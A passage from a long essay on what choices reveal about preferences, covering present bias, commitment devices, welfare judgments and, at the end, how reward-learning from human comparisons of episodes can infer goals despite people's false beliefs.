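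According to Beeminder, Will Wilkinson replied to Cowen that doing what you are motivated to do differs from acting in your own self-interest. He is right, so we can't infer from the student's scrolling that it was good for her. But self-interest also differs from overall preference. A volunteer who stays late at a homeless shelter may be acting against her self-interest while doing what she ranks first. Wilkinson's point about self-interest is therefore compatible with Cowen's claim that the student ranked scrolling first.

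Other objections apply more directly. Beeminder points out that people also choose to use commitment devices, which suggests they wish to act differently. A reader quoted in CBS News' *How Do You Define Time Management?* thinks people spend time out of habit on what they have done before, not on what they like. If the student opened the app out of habit, she may not have ranked anything at nine o'clock. CBS News also objects that doing what you want at each moment is only passing the time, because managing time means planning over a longer period. By that definition, people could differ in how well they manage their time.

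Cowen and Landsburg could both fall back on defining preference as choice. It would then be true by definition that New Yorkers prefer New York and that everyone does what she prefers. But an economist who defines preference this way has given up making claims about states of mind, and "lie" and "illusion" are such claims. Landsburg can't show that the respondent is lying without knowing what she thinks about Vermont, and he can't learn that from a preference defined only by where she chooses to live.

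### What beliefs and options add

Some disputes remain even when people say exactly which sense of "preference" they mean, because a choice depends on the chooser's beliefs as well as their ranking of the options. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be badly wrong about what Sam will eat next. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes two men, Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed.

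Sam is mistaken about the activity, Tony is mistaken about which options he has, and the student who hears a false rumour about her exam is mistaken about what will follow from her choice. In each case, an observer has to know what the person believes to infer any preference from the choice. Beck calls this the argument from belief. It counts against the claim that preferences are nothing but choices, because if they were, information about the choice would be enough to identify the preference.

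Choices can also misrepresent preferences when the options are poor. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. Her beliefs are accurate and she has thought it through, so the defender can fairly conclude that she ranked the job first. But she ranked it first among very poor options, and Edelman says she really prefers a better situation. He also worries that companies can limit the options on purpose, for instance by making people need a car to get to work or a social media account to find a job. Such a company could then point to its sales as proof that people prefer its product.

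Edelman would give more weight to choices that express a person's values, which he would identify by interviewing people about how they came to consider their options. Janet would have found a wider range of options if she had been looking for ways to take responsibility for her family than if she had been looking for any job that paid. He does not claim that anyone could run such interviews at the scale a recommender system needs. A narrow range of options also may not show a lack of values, since a mother with no money may value responsibility a great deal and still have only one way to exercise it.

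Some preferences are for outcomes that no individual can choose. One critic of Rothbard's position gave the example of a prude whose highest preference is for a free market with a ban on pornography. He can't impose the ban or pay millions of strangers to abstain, so nothing he does will reveal this preference. The Mises Institute article answers that the doctrine concerns only the choices a person faces, not how he ranks possible states of affairs. This is a fair answer, but it means the doctrine leaves out many of the preferences that matter in politics, which are like the prude's. One of Alexander's readers made the same point about pollution. A driver can value clean air and keep driving without hypocrisy, since her own car makes almost no difference to the air, so her choice to drive is evidence only of her preferences about driving.

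### Sen on commitment

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) raises a different problem by distinguishing *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, you have sympathy for her, and helping her makes you feel better too. If the news does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act from commitment. A person with this motive can therefore choose an option that she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative.

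Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The first boy could have chosen the small apple out of either sympathy or politeness. If he would have done so out of sympathy, the reply is correct, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend get the large one. His annoyance suggests that he would have done so out of politeness while wanting the large one.

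Whether such a boy acts against his preference depends partly on what "preference" means. Hausman counts commitments as part of a total preference, which is how he treats Jill's promise to stay sober, so in his sense a boy who politely takes the small apple prefers to take it. To that extent the dispute is verbal. Sen's larger, substantive objection is that economists give each person a single ranking and then use it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to be done and her actual behaviour. Hausman's broad sense of preference fits her behaviour but, as he would agree, not her welfare.

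Whether people weigh commitments against other things at all is also a factual question. Earlier, the breach of Jill's promise was worth −8 and the taste of the wine 5, so a wine worth 9 to her would outweigh the promise. For someone who thinks a promise settles the matter, no wine would outweigh it. One dinner cannot show which sort of person Jill is, because both would drink water. A series of dinners with better and better wine might, but it would show only where she gives in, if she does, and not whether the wine outweighed the promise or her resolve failed.

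### Hausman and his critics

Philosophers currently debate what economists mean, or ought to mean, by "preference". Hausman's answer is a total subjective comparative evaluation. He bases this on economists' practice of assuming that someone who knows her options takes the one she prefers. For that to hold, her preferences must include everything that affects her choice, apart from her beliefs and the constraints she faces.

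He also argues that preferences can't be choices, because economists attribute preferences over things that the person has no power to choose. In a two-player game, the first player's move may determine which outcomes the second player can pick from. To move sensibly, the first player has to rank outcomes that only the second can bring about. Likewise, a voter chooses how to mark her ballot, but she does so because of who she wants to win, and she can't choose the winner. Her past vote for P over Q helps predict her choice between R and S only as evidence of what she thinks of the candidates' policies and personalities.

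In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner rejects both Hausman's definition of preference and the search for one. He points out that the economists who built the post-war theory deliberately left preference undefined. He also takes Hausman to imply that people form preferences by weighing every consideration, which cognitive science gives us no reason to believe. Hausman replies that he never meant this, though he admits that some of his wording suggests it. He says that a total ranking differs from a partial one but can still be careless, unstable or based on a whim. He also thinks the post-war economists misdescribed their own practice. The reply succeeds, but it leaves "evaluation" meaning little more than a ranking that influences choice, and Angner might reasonably ask what the word adds.

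Guala agrees with Hausman that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs, but doubts that preferences have to be mental. He treats them as belief-dependent dispositions to choose, which committees, animals and robots can have as well as people. Hausman accepts this criticism. He now says that his account covers only human preferences and is therefore less general than one that identifies preferences with choices.

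Thoma offers the most developed recent defence of revealed preference. Her coffee drinker ranks coffee and tea differently on quiet days and on days with meetings. To describe her consistently, a theorist has to say she ranks much more specific options, such as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people hold attitudes this detailed. On a quiet day the woman just likes the taste of coffee and doesn't think about meetings. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economic models are not states of mind and that economists do better to treat them as patterns in what people choose or would choose. Treating preferences this way also lets economists avoid taking a position on psychology and apply the same theory to people who decide in quite different ways.

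Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. The woman chose coffee one day and tea the next, and an observer who recorded both choices will still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. Any ranking that ignores such circumstances is an idealisation, whether it is mental or behavioural. Beck adds that a mental state need not be conscious. The woman's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet days and to tea before meetings, even if she notices only part of it at a time. If an economist watches her only on quiet days, he might fit a utility function that always puts coffee first. The function would match every choice he saw but misdescribe what produces her choices, as he would discover when she chose tea before her next meeting.

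Thoma can reply that her view covers what the woman *would* choose before a meeting as well as what she has chosen. Hausman responds that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice, and that the prediction is true because the woman is now disposed to choose tea if she believes she faces that decision. He calls such a disposition a mental preference.

To deal with mistakes like Tony's, Thoma describes a person's options as the person believes them to be, and includes a feature only if believing in it would change what the person chooses. Hausman notes that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, though they eat at the same restaurant, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour what either of them chose. Beck objects that Thoma still relies on information about motives, because the features that change a person's choices are just the ones she cares about. This objection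 seems too quick, because an experimenter could find out that meetings matter by scheduling some and watching what the woman drinks, without any view on why they matter. But the experimenter would still need to know that the woman believed the meetings were real, and Thoma accepts that economists have to appeal to beliefs.

For the student's evening, this debate matters less than how far an economist is willing to look into the reasons for a ranking. Hausman's evaluations and Thoma's patterns both rank options with everything counted, so neither would justify concluding that a student who studies enjoys it. An economist who records only that the student ranks study at 6 and scrolling at 1 can't say how much of either number comes from the activity itself, and has to start again if the exam is cancelled. Hausman thinks economists already do better than this, because their models connect a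 person's ranking of actions to her ranking of the consequences and her beliefs about how likely they are. These models need information about her beliefs, which choices alone seldom provide.

### Which claims choices can support

| Claim | Sense of "prefer" it needs | Could choice data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "She had tea, so she ranked tea first" | Overall | Yes, if we know what she believed and which options she thought she had, and if she was not acting from habit or weakness |
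| "She likes coffee better than tea" | Intrinsic | Only choices on days when nothing else depends on the drink |
| "New Yorkers who say they would rather leave are lying" | The same sense in the poll and in the choice | No; someone has to ask what they took the question to mean |
| "The student only imagines that she would rather study" | Overall | Not that evening's choice alone |
| "Janet wants this job" | Overall, among the jobs open to her | Yes, but it shows nothing about jobs she could not get |
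| "The prude doesn't really want a ban" | Overall, between states of affairs he cannot choose | No |
| "The boy is better off with the small apple, since he would have chosen it" | None; the claim is about welfare | Not without knowing why he would have chosen it |

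## When the ranking changes between planning and acting

The student who scrolls at nine o'clock and says she wishes she were studying may have changed her ranking since the morning. At breakfast she ranked an evening of study above an evening of scrolling, counting everything she expected to follow from each. At nine she counts the same things, the exam is still on, and she enjoys each activity as much as before. But she now ranks scrolling first, because the evening has arrived and she gives more weight to what is about to happen than to what comes later.

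Economists usually model this with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. A person counts what happens now at its full value and multiplies everything later by a factor β:

U = u₀ + β × (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the worth of what happens now, and the other terms are the worth of what happens in each later period. A β of 1 means no present bias, and a smaller β means a stronger bias. (The full model also discounts each further period at an ordinary rate, which is zero here.)

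At nine o'clock, scrolling scores 6 − 5β and study scores 2 + 4β, so she scrolls whenever β is below 4/9. If β is 0.4, scrolling scores 4 and study scores 3.6. At breakfast, the whole evening is still in the future, so β multiplies the activities as well as their effects. Scrolling then scores 0.4 × (6 − 5) = 0.4 and study scores 0.4 × (2 + 4) = 2.4, so she plans to study. She would make the same plan with any β above zero, because β multiplies both totals.

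Her intrinsic ranking stays at 6 to 2 all day. Her ranking at nine would be the full overall ranking if β were 1 and the intrinsic ranking if β were 0. Present bias therefore moves her overall ranking towards her intrinsic ranking as the activity gets close.

Ordinary impatience doesn't reverse the ranking. Suppose that every day of delay, including the first, multiplies an outcome's worth by 0.4. Scrolling is still worth more tonight, at 4 against 3.6, but it would also have been worth more the day before, at 1.6 against 1.44, so she would have planned to scroll. The ranking reverses only if she gives the present extra weight that a future day doesn't get until it arrives.

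On this account, Tyler Cowen is right that at nine o'clock she is doing what she ranks first, and she is right that she ranked study first earlier in the day.

### Three explanations of one evening

The threshold of 4/9 for β is the same as the earlier one for *p*, the probability that the exam goes ahead, below which the student would rather scroll. The two match because β and *p* both multiply the later effects. A third number, *v*, for how much she cares about her marks, would multiply them too. Scrolling then scores 6 − 5βpv and studying scores 2 + 4βpv. An observer who sees her scroll learns at most that the product βpv is below 4/9.

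| Why later effects count for only 0.4 | At nine o'clock | Plan the day before | If the lecturer confirms the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.4) | Scrolls, 4 to 3.6 | Study, 2.4 to 0.4 | Still scrolls |
| A false belief (*p* = 0.4) | Scrolls, 4 to 3.6 | Scrolling, 4 to 3.6 | Studies, 6 to 1 |
| Different values (*v* = 0.4) | Scrolls, 4 to 3.6 | Scrolling, 4 to 3.6 | Still scrolls |

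Anyone who wants to help her needs to know which row of the table describes her. News about the exam helps only the student with the false belief, and a lock on the phone would just annoy the one who doesn't care much about marks. In this simple example, you could find out which student she is by asking about her plan and telling her the truth about the exam. But the table holds only if her beliefs and values are the same on both days. If the mistaken student hears the false rumour at noon, she will also plan to study and then scroll.

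### What a change of plan can prove

Many researchers have treated a systematic change of plan as a sign of present bias. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, people chose a snack a week in advance, then got an unexpected chance to change their choice when the snack arrived. About 50 per cent chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20 per cent did so on the day.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present bias at all could produce these figures. Suppose that each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfull on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better for them by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know in advance how she will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 per cent of people don't know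 and the other 62 per cent do, the share choosing the healthy snack in advance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 per cent. On the day everyone knows, and only the 20 per cent who feel overfull choose it. About 30 per cent of the group switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The paper gives 38 per cent, but a fifth of the people who didn't know will feel overfull and keep the healthy snack.)

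The paper's main theorem generalises the example to options that lie along a line, such as how much of a task to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. This includes any choice between two options. If an analyst knows the person's full advance ranking, the person's later choices are incompatible with time-consistent preferences only if she ranks one option above another in advance and always reverses that ranking when the time comes. A second theorem also assumes that each further step along the line is worth less than the one before. An advance ranking with more than one peak would then be incompatible too. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment that has found either pattern.

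Suppose the student plans each morning to study that evening, but scrolls instead on nine evenings out of ten. She could still be free of present bias if scrolling is better by 1 on those nine evenings, studying is better by 10 on the tenth, and she can't tell in the morning which kind of evening it will be. When she makes the plan, studying is ahead by 0.1 on average. If she scrolls every evening despite planning to study, this kind of uncertainty can't explain it. But the theorem also assumes that she forecasts correctly, so even then she might be overoptimistic about her evenings rather than present-biased.

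The theorem shows that an innocent explanation is possible, but not that it is likely. An analyst with good reason to think that the student's evenings are all alike can dismiss that explanation. But circumstances seem to matter a great deal in experiments on food and work. When Sally Sadoff and colleagues gave people two opportunities to revise their food choices, the tendency to switch to unhealthier food had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 between the two occasions. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people explain between 4 and 11 per cent of the variation in those revisions.

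Estimates of β are just as fragile. In one of the paper's examples, someone who has to divide a task between two sessions plans to do half in each. In the first session she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. On the usual assumptions, her β is 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. Other assumptions about what she learns, and when, fit the same data perfectly and give anything from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean she gives extra weight to the *future*.

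We can learn more from the prices a person would pay than from his choices alone. Suppose that, a week ahead, a man would pay $1 to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one, with the money due much later. On the day, there is a 20 per cent chance that he would pay $5 to get the healthy snack instead, and an 80 per cent chance that he would pay $1 to get the unhealthy one, with the money due at the same later date. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to him than the unhealthy one. Hunger can explain why his price varies from day to day, but not why the average has fallen from $1, provided that he forecasts correctly and that later money is worth the same to him whether he is hungry or full.

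An analyst who knows which trades the student would accept still cannot work out her β without knowing how much she prefers scrolling to studying as an activity. At breakfast she would give up a later benefit worth 5 to make sure that she studies. At nine, with a β of 0.4, she would need an extra later benefit worth 1 before she would open her notes. If the analyst knows that scrolling is ahead by 4 as an activity, he can calculate that β is 0.4. If he thinks it is ahead by 2, he gets 0.25, and if he thinks it is ahead by 6, he gets 0.5. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin avoided this problem by asking people how much work they would do for later pay, using work that had almost no other lasting effects. Someone with a β of 0.8 who would do such a task for $8 when asked in advance will want $10 on the day.

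### Paying for a restriction

A *commitment device* is a restriction that someone places on her own later choices. For example, the student might give her phone to a flatmate until morning. If she expected to choose in the evening as she would choose now, she would have no reason to do this, since it could only prevent her from responding to new information. So if she gives up the phone, she probably expects that she would otherwise use it in a way she does not now want to.

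If she doesn't pay, we learn much less. She may not realise that she will scroll, or she may realise it and still want to keep her options open. Suppose that by nine she will know whether the lecturer has cancelled the exam. By giving up the phone, she gains 5 if the exam is on, because she will study instead of scrolling, but loses 4 if it is off. She should refuse whenever the chance of cancellation is above 5/9, however sure she is that she would otherwise waste the evening. People also accept restrictions carelessly or to please an experimenter. For these reasons, Strack and Taubinsky conclude that even combining data on commitment with data on changes of plan does not yield a single figure for β.

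*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides detailed evidence on phone use. In March and April 2020, the researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The experiment ran until late July, and they analysed data from the 1,933 people who completed it. An app recorded each person's time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers then ran two randomised treatments, and some people received both.

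In the first, a quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less, or 39 per cent less, than people without the offer. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests a habit, meaning that using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow.

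In the second treatment, 60 per cent of the participants could set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89 per cent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the final three weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, although 42 per cent would give up nothing.

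This is better evidence of present bias than a change of plan, because someone whose tastes merely vary from day to day has no reason to pay for a limit. Allcott and colleagues also address the worry about careless choices by showing that participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who used them most tended to be those who said they wanted to cut down. But the app also warned people five minutes and one minute before a limit, which would help anyone who loses track of time. The student who looks up and finds that it is eleven may never have ranked scrolling first.

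The experiment also shows that people can have the right beliefs about the future and hardly act on them. Participants accurately predicted that cutting down would make it easier to use the apps less later. Those who knew a paid period was coming could have prepared by cutting down early, but they cut down by only 5 minutes a day, about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of the habit. So correcting the student's beliefs might not change her behaviour, even if her values are the ones she claims.

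The researchers estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total. This estimate is more than double the measured effect of the limits, and it depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts the figure below 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

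In the model, a person values her use of the apps at one level beforehand, then acts as if each minute were worth something extra. This extra value causes the 48 minutes of use, which measure how far the two rankings differ. We can call those minutes *excessive* only if we have already decided to trust the earlier ranking. The participants' reports of how they felt give only weak support for trusting it. Paying people to cut down improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

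### Enjoyment before and during a task

Planning has its own faults, as Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach found in a series of experiments described in *Our shifting motivations* (Fradera, 2015). In one, 102 people rated jokes for five cents each and said how much it mattered to them that the jokes were funny. Those asked during the task cared more about this than those asked beforehand.

Another experiment, with 401 people, compared predictions with behaviour. The task was to rate either jokes or passages from computer manuals, for five or ten cents an item. Some participants only predicted how many of the 30 items they would do. They expected to do about 24 on average, whether the items were jokes or manual passages, and those offered ten cents expected to do more. The participants who did the task stopped after about 20 jokes or 13 manual passages, and the rate of pay made no difference.

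The planners had thought about the money and hardly at all about the boredom. Surveys at a gym and a science museum showed a similar pattern. While they were there, visitors cared more about enjoying the activity than they did at other times, but their concern for later benefits, such as better health, stayed the same.

If importance ratings are a fair guide, people who start an activity come to care more about the present, not less about the future. We couldn't tell from the student's choices which of these is happening to her. Instead of multiplying later effects by 0.4, we could divide the worth of each activity by 0.4, which makes scrolling 15 − 5 = 10 and study 5 + 4 = 9, so she still scrolls. But the first description makes it sound as if she gives too little weight to her future at nine o'clock, while the second leaves open whether she gives too little weight to her evening when she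 plans it at breakfast.

She may also be wrong about how much she will enjoy it. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, report that online workers who were told their next task would pay extra expected to enjoy it less than other workers did, but then enjoyed it more. They misjudged the activity itself rather than its consequences, presumably because they took the extra pay as a sign that the task was unpleasant.

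Taking away the reward for an activity may not restore how people ranked the activity before they were rewarded. In a famous experiment that Fishbach and Woolley discuss, children who had received a "Good Player Award" for drawing drew less once they no longer expected an award. The reward seems to have changed what drawing was worth to them. Psychologists try to measure an activity's worth apart from its consequences by ending the official part of a session and watching who continues. If people were rewarded earlier, this method may measure a value that the reward has already changed.

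In Woolley and Fishbach's final experiment, most people chose a dull task that paid more over a fun one that paid less. The researchers then steered other people towards one task or the other, and those who ended up with the dull task regretted it more. This shows that when a plan and a later feeling conflict, the plan is sometimes the mistake, but the sums were too small to show that people should take more enjoyable jobs.

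### Which ranking should count?

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices without deciding which mental state lies behind them. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, in any situation that counts as evidence. The student chooses study at breakfast and scrolling at nine, so neither is better for her by this standard. Online poker is worse than scrolling both as an activity and in its effects, so she would never choose it over scrolling at either time, and the standard can still rule it out. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices people make when they misunderstand their situation. The analyst could then exclude a choice based on the false rumour, but a present-biased student understands her situation, so both of her choices remain.

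Many behavioural economists want a more definite answer, so they look for the preferences a person would have if she made no mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as decisions people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls this approach *preference purification* and endorses it for measuring welfare, but he has serious reservations about using it to steer people's choices.

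Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that prevents her from satisfying them. Nobody explains this agent's psychology or why she should exist. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low, so removing the error does not reveal a true price.

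Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably made one. Believing the false rumour about the exam is the same kind of mistake, because there is a fact about whether the exam will take place, but there is no similar fact about what β should be. Saying that the student would study if she had complete self-control assumes that her breakfast ranking is the one she should act on. Their objection therefore seems right about present bias but much weaker against correcting false beliefs.

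A defender of purification can reply that the student herself favors her breakfast ranking. She holds it for most of the day, might pay to enforce it, and abandons it only when the phone is in her hand. This would be a good reply if her judgments at those other times were independent, but Woolley and Fishbach's results suggest that they share an error, since people underrate enjoyment both before an activity and after it. Suppose the textbook is so dull that an evening with it is worth −4 to her, not the 2 she imagined at breakfast. Studying is then worth 0 overall and scrolling 1. She would be right to scroll even if she had no present bias, and enforcing her plan would leave her worse off overall.

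Suppose instead that the plan is sound. Whether she has reason to stick to it at nine o'clock is still disputed. Imagine two evenings, each followed by an exam. With a β of 0.4, this is how she ranks the possibilities on the first evening:

| First evening | Second evening | Worth to her on the first evening |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | Study | 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 |
| Study | Study | 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0 |
| Scroll | Scroll | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 |
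| Study | Scroll | 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0 |

She would rather study on both evenings than scroll on both. But she would most like to scroll tonight and study tomorrow, and tomorrow she will want to put off studying again. Some philosophers conclude that she should judge whole policies rather than single evenings. Others compare her to a group of people who all do better if everyone cooperates.

Johanna Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that such arguments either fail or are unnecessary. If the standard is the student's preferences at the time, she still prefers to scroll tonight, and the merits of a policy give her no reason to do otherwise. If the standard is something deeper, such as what she fundamentally wants, it may favour studying tonight without any appeal to policies. Scrolling tonight may also strengthen the habit and make scrolling tomorrow more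 tempting, which could change which option is better. That effect is a consequence of tonight's choice, so it belongs in the second term of the formula.

A designer doesn't have to give either ranking complete control. In the phone experiment, some participants who reached a limit could extend it only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their brief that if temptation fades quickly, someone deciding now what to do in a few minutes will choose more as she would have in advance. Both activities then lie in the future, so β no longer gives scrolling an advantage. Unlike the student at breakfast, she now knows how dull the textbook is. If she still wants to scroll after the wait, present bias is a less likely explanation.

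## Inferring an objective from choices between short episodes

An economist who watches how the student spends her evenings has to interpret her choices. Engineers who train a system on people's choices face the same problem, but they fix a rule for interpreting the choices in advance, and a computer applies it.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method, a person watches two short recordings of a robot or program acting and says which she prefers. A computer uses many such answers to estimate how rewarding she finds each thing in the recordings. Engineers then train the robot or program to collect as much of this estimated reward as it can.

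Each recording is a *partial trajectory*, or episode, which is a finite sequence of situations and actions. A *reward function* r(s, a) scores taking action *a* in situation *s*, counting only what happens in that step. A *value function* V(s) estimates all the reward still to come from situation *s*. If a chess player cares only about winning, only the winning move earns a reward, but a position in which she is a queen ahead has a high value because she expects it to lead to a win. Value therefore depends both on what a person wants, which the reward function expresses, and on what she believes will happen next.

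To learn the rewards, the computer gives each episode a score and assumes that people usually choose the one with the higher score:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95 per cent. The computer adjusts the rewards to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. But first someone has to decide how to turn rewards into a score, which means deciding what people compare when they choose.

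### Three scoring rules

| Rule | Score of an episode | What the person compares |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | Only what happens in the episode |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] | How close each action comes to the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(z) | The episode and the expected future from its last situation |

Each sum runs over the steps of the episode, and *z* is its last situation. V*(s) is the total reward someone can expect from *s* if she acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the same, except that she takes action *a* first. Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

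Partial return treats a choice as an intrinsic preference between episodes. Bootstrapped return treats it as an overall preference, and its formula is the two-term formula again, with the episode as the activity and V(z) as the expected worth of what follows. V(z) is a forecast, because people usually answer before they know what comes of the episode. (Feedback that they give afterwards raises other questions.)

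Each of the student's evenings can be treated as a one-step episode. Scrolling has a partial return of 6 and a bootstrapped return of 1, while studying has a partial return of 2 and a bootstrapped return of 6. The highest bootstrapped return available to her is 6, so the cumulative advantage is 0 for studying and −5 for scrolling.

Suppose she compares whole futures and so nearly always picks study. A computer that assumes partial return can fit these choices only by giving study the larger reward. With enough answers, it will set study's reward 5 higher, although study is 4 worse as an activity. The computer has learned how much better study is as a decision and recorded that as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake.

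While the exam is still scheduled, the mistake does no harm, because the assistant recommends study and the student wants to study. More generally, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that an agent that treats advantages as rewards will rank ways of acting correctly, provided that the world works as it did when the advantages were calculated. But if the lecturer cancels the exam, the student's assistant will keep recommending study.

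Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all recent work had assumed partial return, and give an example in which it seems plainly wrong. In one recording, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised during the recording, so the car that is about to crash gets the higher partial return. They propose scoring episodes by *regret*, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

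Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return rank the student's two evenings the same way because both evenings start from the same situation. When the starting situations differ, the rankings can differ too. Suppose one chess player makes a careless move but is still winning, and another finds the best defence in a lost position. Bootstrapped return ranks the careless move higher because that player ends up in the better position, while cumulative advantage ranks the defence higher because no other move would have been better. The rules also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins in an episode, bootstrapped return counts the prize, but cumulative advantage lowers the episode's score because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

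### How a false belief changes the choice

Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. Each step earns a reward of −1. In episode A the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge, and in episode B it takes two steps and ends elsewhere. The partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, so someone who compared only what happens in the episodes would choose A.

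But the person may also think about the rest of the journey. Suppose she believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. She might then expect the remaining steps to cost 1 after A and 4 after B. If she believes that the left edge is a dead end, she might expect them to cost 6 after A and 4 after B. (These future costs are only illustrative, and they leave out the reward for reaching the treasure, which is the same in every case.)

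| What she believes | Bootstrapped return of A | Bootstrapped return of B | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid wraps around | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | A |
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 − 6 = −7 | −2 − 4 = −6 | B |

Her goal is the same in both rows, and so are the episodes, but she chooses differently because she expects different things to follow.

Cumulative advantage also lets her beliefs affect her choice, but the computer infers the wrong reward when those beliefs are false. Suppose the left edge is a dead end, but she believes that the grid wraps around. The best result she thinks possible is −2, so she scores A at 0 and B at −4. The computer has the correct map and, under this rule, must treat her as having it too. On that map, A is worse than B by 1. To explain why she rates A higher by 4, the computer has to add an extra reward of 5 for going left. She only wanted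 the treasure, but a robot trained on that reward will push against the left edge.

With bootstrapped return, the computer estimates r and V separately, and it estimates V from her choices instead of calculating it from its own map. V therefore includes her high hopes for the left edge. The designer can discard V, keep r and let the robot plan its route with the correct map. This is one way to fill in the second term of the formula, using the system's forecast while still taking the goals from the person.

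The computer can tell a reward from a hope by looking at her choices between episodes that end in the same situation. V(z) is then the same for both episodes and cancels out, so her choice depends only on what happened along the way. If she found the left edge rewarding in itself, she would prefer the robot to get there early and wait rather than arrive at the last moment. If she only hopes that the edge leads somewhere, she has no reason to prefer the episode with the wait. Similarly, a chess player may nearly always choose the episode in which her opponent loses a queen, but only because she expects the capture to help her win. A system that rewarded captures for their own sake would be making the error named in the title of a follow-up paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

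### What the alignment theorem guarantees

Marklund and Van Roy's *alignment theorem* states conditions under which this separation works. It has two axioms:

- There is a reward function that ranks endless futures as the person does. She prefers one lottery over such futures to another exactly when its expected total reward is higher.
- She has some picture of what the robot will do next and how the world will respond. She prefers one episode to another exactly when she would prefer the future that begins with it and continues as she pictures.

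If both conditions hold, there is a pair of functions r and V for which the bootstrapped return reproduces all her preferences between episodes. In any such pair, r ranks endless futures as she does. This is true even if her beliefs about what comes next are false and the computer has no information about them.

Nobody could directly rank the complete futures in Russell's definition of human objectives. But if the theorem's axioms are acceptable, a computer could recover a person's ranking of them from her answers about finite episodes.

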